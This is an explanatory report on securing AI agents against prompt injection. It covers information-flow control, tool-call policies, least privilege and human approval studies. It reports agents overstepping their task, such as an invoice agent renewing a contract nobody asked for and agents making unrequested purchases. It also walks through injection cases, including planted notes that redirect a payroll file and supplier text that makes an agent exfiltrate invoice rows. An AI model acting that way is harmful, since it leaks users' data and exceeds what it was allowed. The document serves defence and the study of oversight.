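Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Searching the notes is always allowed. Sending is allowed only if the recipient is trusted, for instance because the address is on a list that Maria or her employer has approved. The false address came from an untrusted document and isn't on the list, so the interpreter stops at step 5. It can refuse to send the message, or show Maria the address and ask whether to continue. A rule that `file` can be sent only to people allowed to read it would also stop the message, since the attacker isn't one of them.

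If the notes had contained Bob's usual address, the interpreter would have sent the file without interrupting anyone. But it would still have stopped if Bob had really changed his address that morning, because it only compares the address with a list and doesn't check whether a new address is really his.

The design can also improve privacy. Finding an address in a document is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be a small one running on Maria's own computer. The company that runs the privileged model would then receive her request but none of her documents.

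### What the attacker can still change

Suppose the attacker leaves Bob's address alone but names a different file. A policy that checks only recipients lets the message through because Bob is trusted, and he gets the wrong document. The rule about readers limits the damage to files that Bob may already read.

The attacker could also edit the file itself. If the file is an invoice with new bank details, the agent will send it to the right person from Maria's own account. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example, in which one of several emails tells the quarantined model to write an empty summary and the agent sends it on. A stricter policy could require trusted contents as well as a trusted recipient, but it would also stop Maria's agent from forwarding nearly anything an outsider wrote.

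CaMeL does not aim to prevent harms of this kind, where the attack changes only text. Its developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information from it. In one, the attacker makes the program fail with an error, and an observer can learn something from whether the later steps ran.

### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s that labels data by source and secrecy and blocks actions that would break rules about the labels. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft used it to build an agent called FIDES.

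In the simplest version, each piece of data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. A richer version lists people. Let S(x) be the set of people who may read x, and W(x) the set of people who could have written it. If the agent produces z from x and y, then:

S(z) = S(x) ∩ S(y) and W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y).

If Ana, Bob and Carla may read one document, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the summary.

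A language model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read during the task. This is cautious, since most of that text may not have affected the output, but nobody can reliably tell which parts did. FIDES then enforces two main policies. An agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision. It may send data d to a set of recipients R only if every recipient is allowed to read it (R ⊆ S(d)).

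The policies serve different purposes. The rule about recipients ensures that data goes only to people allowed to have it, but it doesn't prevent an injection, because an attacker could still cause the agent to send something.

If Maria's agent were an ordinary one, the rule about consequential actions would stop it from sending anything after it read a single email, because every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data in variables, as the dual-model pattern does, but it hides only the data that would change the agent's labels. In an email, the agent might see a trusted timestamp and variables that stand for the subject and the body. It can pass the variables to tools without reading them.

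FIDES lets the agent choose each step as it goes, whereas CaMeL fixes the plan in advance. The agent may open a variable if it needs to, but from then on the policies treat its decisions as untrusted.

Many tasks do depend on what the untrusted text contains. Suppose Maria asks her agent to check three emails and put any meeting request in her calendar. The agent can't decide whether to create an event without learning something from the emails. FIDES lets it ask a quarantined model a question that can only be answered "true" or "false". If there is a request, the agent has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar.

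The answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from n options carries log₂ n bits. One bit can't hold "forward the payroll file to this address", so Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept such an answer even though it comes from untrusted text. The attacker can still put a false meeting in Maria's calendar, and the number of bits doesn't measure harm. One of their example lists contains "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". A choice among these carries only about 1.6 bits, but an attacker who can select the last option may have all they want. Developers have to look at what each option does as well as how many there are.

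FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy. This means that if two versions of Maria's files differ only in their secrets, any fixed sequence of steps the agent might carry out has the same visible effects in both. The guarantee doesn't cover which sequence the agent chooses. If the agent searches the web only when it finds redundancies in a secret plan, anyone who sees the search learns about the redundancies. Preventing this would mean banning almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

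In a test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policies switched off and none with them on, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. Hiding data therefore prevented most attacks, and the policies stopped the rest.

The zero came from a test in which the team labeled a field untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A real company doesn't have a list of where attacks will appear. The test shows that the software enforces its rules when the labels are right, but it gives little evidence of how often a company would get them right.

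### Rules for tool calls

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and puts a checkpoint between it and its tools.

Progent's policies are rules about tools and their arguments. A rule might allow the messaging tool only when the recipient is "alice". Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it returns a message that explains the refusal and tells the model to continue the user's task, so that Maria still gets her summary.

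Few people would write a new policy for every request, so a language model writes it. The model bases the first policy on the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. For "summarise the morning's email", the policy would allow only reading emails. As the agent gathers more information, the model proposes updates to the policy, which are dangerous because an attacker's text may have influenced them.

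Progent therefore checks each update with a solver, a program that can definitively answer certain logical questions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy P′ allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. Without approval, the set of permitted actions can only stay the same or shrink, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement".

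On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the user's tasks. Only 6% of policy updates expanded the agent's permissions, so a person wouldn't have to approve many updates.

Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% rate does not test the guarantee. The rate stayed low because the model writing the policies seldom granted attackers what they wanted. The first policy had already reduced the rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

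*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious tool results may cause Progent's update mechanism to relax its limits. The solver prevents this if someone competent handles the approvals, but not if the approver accepts everything.

The request about Bob reveals a different weakness. At the start, nobody knows Bob's address, so the first policy might allow the agent to send a file to anyone. After reading the notes, the model would propose restricting the recipient to the address it found there, which is the attacker's. Because this narrows the policy, Progent would apply it without asking for approval, and the file would go to the attacker without violating monotonic confinement. If the first policy did not allow sending, the same update would be an expansion, and Maria would at least see the address.

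CaMeL stops the message in either case because its tags record that the address came from the notes. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks the arguments of a call without tracking where they came from. Progent also does not cover attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as product descriptions that persuade a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

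A simpler kind of limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. It doesn't require inspecting the agent's decisions. If Maria's agent can't open the payroll folder, no instruction in the stranger's email can make it share the files inside.

Ordinary computers aren't set up for this. Li and colleagues observe that desktop systems give people enough access to do serious damage and rely on three things to prevent it: most people mean well, audits and punishment deter many of the others, and people act fairly slowly. An agent running under Maria's account gets all of her access, but none of these restraints works on it as it would on her.

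OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends giving each agent its own identity. When a user starts a task, the company's systems issue a token that records who asked, which agent is acting and what the task is. The agent exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. A separate service keeps any long-lived passwords, so they never appear in the text the model reads, where an injection could extract them.

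The same guide warns that access to a system isn't permission to do everything the system allows. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A spending cap alone wouldn't catch this, because the supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits.

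OpenAI stresses that an agent's isolation depends on the environment where its harness runs. Starting a harness doesn't automatically sandbox the agent, so a harness started on Maria's laptop can reach whatever her account can reach unless something prevents it.

Network limits matter most when an agent can run programs. A rule about the send tool doesn't help if the agent can write a program that uploads the payroll file by another route. Blocking all connections except those to approved destinations closes these other routes at once. Data can still leave through an approved service if the attacker can read what the agent writes there. Engineers can also overlook features that don't seem like ways to send data. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that found it could pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

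OpenAI gives an example of how these limits combine. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. Rules on the repository reject both changes. The agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not add it to the finished product, and the network limits help contain anything it tries to send. The agent may waste time or propose something harmful, but the harm doesn't reach customers.

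A harness can also make some actions reversible by moving files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, saving a copy before each edit, or leaving an email as a draft. If Maria's agent deletes too much, she can restore the files, whether an attacker or a misunderstanding caused the deletion. OpenAI advises companies to define a recovery path for every kind of consequential action. It also warns that stopping an agent doesn't cancel credentials already issued to other services, and that cancelling them doesn't stop work already under way.

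A disclosure can't be undone once a stranger has seen the payroll. Restrictions on reading and sending therefore have to work in advance, while an agent that only edits documents with a full version history can have more freedom. Anthropic similarly thinks the effort put into safeguards should match what the agent can access.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Companies can use Willison's "lethal trifecta" to quickly identify dangerous agents before working out detailed policies. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An attacker can then plant instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent find private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

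The trifecta describes theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it to cover other damage as well. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Maria's agent has all three. Under the rule, her company could remove A by letting the agent read only emails from trusted senders. It could remove B by running the agent where there is no sensitive data, but an inbox assistant needs access to the inbox to be useful. Or it could restrict C by letting the agent send emails only to trusted recipients or after Maria has checked the draft.

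Meta says an agent should not operate autonomously when its task needs all three properties and can't be split into separate sessions. At a minimum, the agent needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta is researching whether other AI systems could eventually provide that supervision, partly because approvals are disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background.

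An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. It could begin by browsing the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an agent that could return to the web might leak the internal data.

The rule is easy to apply, but the result depends heavily on what counts as "sensitive". One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that browses the open web and fills in forms without access to private data. An attacker could still use it to post spam. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam, an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. Meta offers the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

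In a 2025 paper on design patterns, excerpted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, researchers consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less.

### What the guarantees depend on

The guarantees are that untrusted text cannot cause a forbidden action, however it affects the model, if certain conditions hold. For systems that track labels, the guarantees depend on four conditions.

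The labels must be correct. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which gives the software some basis for trusting it, but the text of an email has no such check. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, so an oversight creates a vulnerability without anyone noticing. The systems also trust whatever the user types. If Maria pastes a paragraph from the stranger's email into her request, the stranger's text is wrongly labeled as trusted.

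The policies must be correct and complete. *Extending the Formalism* calls writing them by hand "error-prone". Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system of access rules. He is nervous about ordinary users having to think about security policies.

The software that enforces the policies must also be secure. Li and colleagues cite CVE-2026-25253, a 2026 flaw in which a single click let attackers run their own programs on the computer of someone using a local AI agent, without involving the model.

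Finally, this approach assumes that nobody has altered the tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) excludes altered tools from what its defence covers, along with mistakes the model makes when nobody is attacking it. For example, an agent that misreads "delete last month's emails from this person" is following a trusted instruction, so the labels give no reason to stop it.

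These conditions are demanding, but people can inspect them. An auditor can read the rule that governs step 5 and test it with a false address, whereas nobody can tell from a model's weights which email will fool it. If a rule is wrong, an engineer can correct it the same day, and the correction applies to every later attempt, however the attacker words it. This is the best argument for putting the limits outside the model, though it rests on design rather than test results. Most reported success rates come from fixed sets of attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that earlier defences also looked strong until attackers adapted to them.

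### The cost in finished tasks

Enforcement makes agents less useful. Costa and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

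Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also work at Microsoft, put the loss from such defences at up to 30%. That matches the average difference of about 30 percentage points between the first and last rows over all 97 tasks. The loss varied a lot by type of task, though. FIDES lost 16 points in office work and 46 in banking.

Part of the loss comes from the model's mistakes. GPT-4o confused variable names and opened data it didn't need. On travel tasks, most of which require at most a summary of untrusted text, OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's score from 41% to 68%. These losses should shrink as models improve.

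Better models won't recover the rest. Over 40% of the banking and messaging tasks require the agent to read something and then decide what to do, such as opening a bill and paying it. The policies block many of these on purpose, because an attacker could exploit an agent that pays whatever a document asks for. One task got through unexpectedly. The user had asked for a password change if there was a suspicious transaction, and the agent satisfied the policy by judging a payment suspicious from its amount alone, skipping most of the evidence because it never opened the untrusted description.

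CaMeL appears to reduce performance less than FIDES does. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The difference may partly reflect the newer model in the CaMeL test, OpenAI's o3.

Results for Progent also depend on the model. Shi and colleagues found little loss with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that develops agent-security tools, used Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. Under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of user tasks with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, and called the model about 15 times as often.

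Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison, between a defended agent that works alone and an undefended agent whose actions nobody checks, is unfair. Many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action, so a fair comparison would measure how much each agent can finish with a given number of approvals. They define TCR@k as the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k approvals per task.

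An ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks when it ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and no approvals were allowed. Adding labels and policies raised this to 35.5%, because the agent then needed approval only for actions that broke a policy. FIDES completed 50.1%. By this measure, enforcement increases what an agent can do without approval.

The team then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the agent about the policies. The agent can see which tools would require approval, and before it opens a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without approvals. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, it completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%) but needed 19 approvals rather than 37.

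Some tasks need no approvals. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of Reddit and GitLab, injections diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. None diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks without requesting approval. The tasks suited it, though, because the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, which it could do without reading what anyone had written.

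For tasks that do depend on untrusted text, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the text once instead of approving each action. If a colleague emails Maria a list of ten things to do, she can read the email and vouch for it, and the agent then works through the list without stopping. She makes one decision instead of ten, but it covers everything in the email, including any line an attacker has added. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would allow legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

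## The case for human approval, and how well people catch attacks

Several systems that enforce limits outside the model also assume, as Kolluri and colleagues did, that a person will allow legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. CaMeL, Progent and Meta's Rule of Two can all refer decisions to a person when software can't settle them, so their security depends partly on how well people decide.

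One good reason to ask Maria for approval is that she knows what she meant. If her agent misread a request to delete one person's emails, she would object as soon as she saw forty other senders on the list.

People also know things about their own circumstances that nobody has told the software. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would block a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and would be too permissive for one who never wants to share those details. People can also check facts outside the software. If Bob's address seems to have changed, for example, Maria can phone him to confirm it.

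Users form some preferences only while the agent is working. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use a browser agent and found that the participants' idea of a correct result often changed along the way. The researchers therefore expect human review to remain important even as models improve.

Finally, a person can answer for a decision. If a payment goes wrong, Maria's employer can ask her why she allowed it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which makes an organisation answer for it. Under its conditions, oversight counts only if the approver has an independent basis for judgement, gets the evidence before the damage happens, and can stop the action. Otherwise Maria takes the blame for something she had no real chance to prevent.

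### What the person sees

The most familiar form of human approval is a prompt before a single action. Until August 2026, Claude Code stopped by default before each action and showed the user the command it was about to run. The user could allow it, refuse it or click "don't ask again". When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, four used such prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to switch this off or approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for the browser.

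In plan review, the agent shows the user its intended steps before it starts work. Magentic-UI, the Microsoft Research agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, also lets the user edit them. For example, someone buying museum tickets can change the plan to use the museum's website instead of a reseller's. Anthropic, whose Claude Code also offers plan review, acknowledges that the method only works if the plan is short enough for people to read.

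Some agents let the user watch their work as it happens. Magentic-UI shows a running text of the agent's steps next to a live view of its browser, and the user can take over the browser at any point. Operator, an earlier browser agent from OpenAI, had a "watch mode" that required the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for work other than programming, splits a long task into visible subtasks so that the user can step in between them.

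An agent can also ask the user what they want, and Anthropic trains Claude to do this when it is unsure. Before deleting anything, for instance, Maria's agent could ask whether she meant only last month's emails from that sender. This is easier for her to answer than a technical request for permission because it is an ordinary question about her own intentions.

The last form is a warning before a step that is hard to undo. Magentic-UI asks for explicit approval before it makes a payment. Operator asked before actions with real-world consequences and declined some high-risk tasks. Tool developers can also mark a tool as destructive in its description, which signals the agent to pause. Anthropic says none of these methods is fully reliable, partly because the model often lacks the context that determines how serious an action is. For example, deleting a database is routine if it holds test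 data but serious if it holds the only copy of the company's orders.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, from Claude Code and other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting most of them directly.

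People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

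That is plausible, although people who approve each step have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse a step instead. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Suspicion of an attack is not among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. The figures show that people actively steer their agents, which helps against misunderstandings, but they give little indication of whether the same people would notice a hijacking.

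Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, more than twice its rate on the simplest tasks and more often than users interrupted it. These questions may help catch misread instructions, but they protect much less against injection, because a model that treats the stranger's request as part of Maria's task has no obvious reason to ask her about it.

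People also seem to supervise agents less as tasks get more complex. Among other companies' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### Do people notice a hijacked agent?

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate from a pile of CVs, planning a trip or replying to email. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In the email task, it sent private information to an outsider and deleted the evidence. The researchers told participants to concentrate on their work and didn't present the study as a security test.

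Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among participants who saw a single security notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something. With a reminder beside every response, 20.0% did. Even when an alert interrupted the work as the agent produced suspicious output, only 25.0% noticed anything.

The alerts helped most where checking was easy. In a web search task, the share of participants who noticed the attack rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in the email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Technical professionals did slightly worse than everyone else. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more because of the warnings, which they took as a sign of careful design.

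The differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall. The method description lists three groups of about 100 people, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Because every task contained an attack, the experiment can't show how often people would raise false alarms. It also measured what people reported later, so it doesn't show whether they would have refused a specific request to send the data.

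### What people approve

Anthropic tested approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers in a programming exercise. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode, a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

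Human review would also have added little to auto mode. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code. The test also suited a classifier, since software can recognise a dangerous command without knowing what the user wanted. People are better at catching actions that look harmless but that nobody asked for, such as the invoice-processing agent's attempt to renew a software subscription.

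Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied requests of that kind. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. No attacker was involved, but seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

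People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that nobody had requested. One of the seven unrequested actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome and which 30 of the 34 people in this group allowed. Excluding that call, the group stopped about 68% and let through roughly a third. People were still much better at stopping unrequested actions than at spotting the dangerous command.

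Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the agent asked them about. Setting rules in advance saves attention only if people are willing to commit to "allow" or "never", and most people in this group were not.

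### What a better prompt can do

The content of the approval prompt matters a great deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent save the full invoice data, row by row, in a file named report.csv. It then requests permission to send the auditor that file. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

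The team had 80 volunteers judge twelve requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
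| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, fewer than half as many as with the ordinary prompt. They also took about twice as long to decide and refused a few more legitimate requests. Most of the reduction in harmful approvals came from showing more information. Linking the steps may have reduced them further, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

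Making a record easier to read doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and twelve participants found errors faster with it. But their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Programmers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. These were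 ordinary bugs rather than hijacking, but a supervisor who feels sure after a quick look is a problem in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that supervising an agent can protect people. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, on web pages designed to manipulate visitors. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, participants avoided the manipulation better when overseeing the agent, but their attention narrowed and the work took more mental effort.

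The detection rates in these experiments can't be compared directly, but differences in how often harmful requests appeared probably explain much of the gap. Half of the requests in the invoice study were harmful, as were seven of the 18 in Yan's, so attentive participants soon learned that they were expected to refuse some. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Attacks on a real mailbox are also rare, so the 13.6% figure is more relevant to Maria than the higher ones.

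### Warnings and automation before agents

Older research on other kinds of software, though not directly about prompt injection, found similar behaviour, which makes the new results less surprising. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested, and a 2010 study in which people accepted consent forms because they looked like others they had seen. A 2013 study found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design.

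Research on automation has found that people monitor a system less closely once it has proved reliable. They also tend to accept its recommendations without looking for other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Bainbridge's "ironies of automation", in which a machine that takes over routine work leaves people to handle its failures but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports early signs of such problems with AI. Experienced developers who oversee programming agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

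### What an approval prompt can't show

Even an attentive person may be unable to spot an indirect injection because, as Anthropic points out, the user never sees the malicious content. An approval prompt shows Maria what the agent wants to do, but not the text that caused it. A live view shows her the email as any reader would see it, so white text on a white background stays invisible.

Maria can still judge the action itself, and a payroll file being sent to a strange address should worry her. But if a hidden line in a CV makes a recruiter's agent rank a candidate first, the recruiter sees only a ranking that looks like any other. To find out that it was wrong, the recruiter would have to read the CVs, which is the work the agent was meant to save.

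Much of what a supervisor sees also comes from the agent. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a participant ordering pizza believed the agent's log when it said three items had been added to the cart, although the cart contained two. That was an ordinary mistake, but an attacker who controls an agent may be able to influence its reports as well. Hossain and colleagues therefore build their prompts from a separate record of the agent's tool calls rather than from the agent's own account.

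Data can also leak in a step that needs no approval. Users would not tolerate being asked about every step, so developers have to let some through, and read-only steps are the natural choice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests that these may need no interruption, whereas steps that change something may need confirmation. But opening a web page sends a request to the site's server, and that request can carry private data. EchoLeak, too, involved no separate "send" action for an employee to refuse.

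In the invoice example, the agent asked before sending, but the damaging step came earlier, when it copied the raw rows into the file. A prompt about that step would have looked like a routine request to save a spreadsheet. Closer attention from the reviewer wouldn't solve either problem. Limits on outgoing connections can help with the first, and labels that follow the data can help with the second.

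### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention as a task goes on. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. An agent can take hundreds of actions in a session. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of reviewing every action.

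Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many do so by reflex. The figure is weak evidence of this, since most prompts concern safe, routine commands that a careful person would also approve. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

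*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Users gain little from carefully reading prompts they can't understand, so unclear prompts make fatigue worse.

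Watching the agent's reasoning is tiring too. Several of the software practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip the reasoning or give up on it because it is too long or takes too much attention.

### Fewer and better prompts

Defenders of human oversight reply that fatigue is a reason to ask people less often and about more important things. Plan review does this by replacing many small decisions with one larger one, which people seem to take more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve single actions.

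Users usually reject plans for reasons other than an attack, though, such as preferring another way to write the program. Approving a plan also protects Maria only if the system then makes the agent follow it, as CaMeL's interpreter does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Without such enforcement, an injection makes this assumption false.

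Asking users only about actions that are hard to undo would remove nearly all approval prompts. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a session with 500 actions would produce about four prompts. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly recommends recording low-risk steps and checking them later, while using a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones.

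Auto mode goes further by letting the classifier decide. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

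Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The main drawback of asking less often is that people see only the actions the software selects, so nobody reviews a dangerous action that the classifier or the list of irreversible actions misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

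Reducing the number of prompts may not make people judge the rest any better, either. For one group in Yan's study, a model let eight routine actions through and left the other ten for people to review, including all seven that went too far. That group stopped 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no more than people who answered all 18 prompts. But the session took only minutes, which is probably too short for fatigue to matter.

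The content of the remaining prompts therefore matters at least as much as their number. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and be easy to verify. A good prompt would show Maria that she asked for a summary of this morning's email, that the agent is now trying to send the payroll file, and that she has never written to the recipient. The harness can take all of this from its own records, and Maria can see in seconds that the action doesn't match her request. A prompt that just asked her to allow a call to the send tool would be much less useful.

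It is still unclear how alert people would be if approval prompts became rare. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure by the agent. When one defect-free task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that the alertness prompted by a failure can fade after a single uneventful task, and Maria's agent might go months between prompts that she ought to refuse.

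## The case for organisational procedures against harms with no attacker

Maria's agent might not face a real attack for months, but it could misread a request today. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that most attackers still found phishing and ransomware more profitable than targeting agents, although it expected this to change. An agent can make a mistake on any task, even without an attacker. A company that stopped every injection would still have to decide where to use agents, what to record about them, and what its staff should do when one causes damage.

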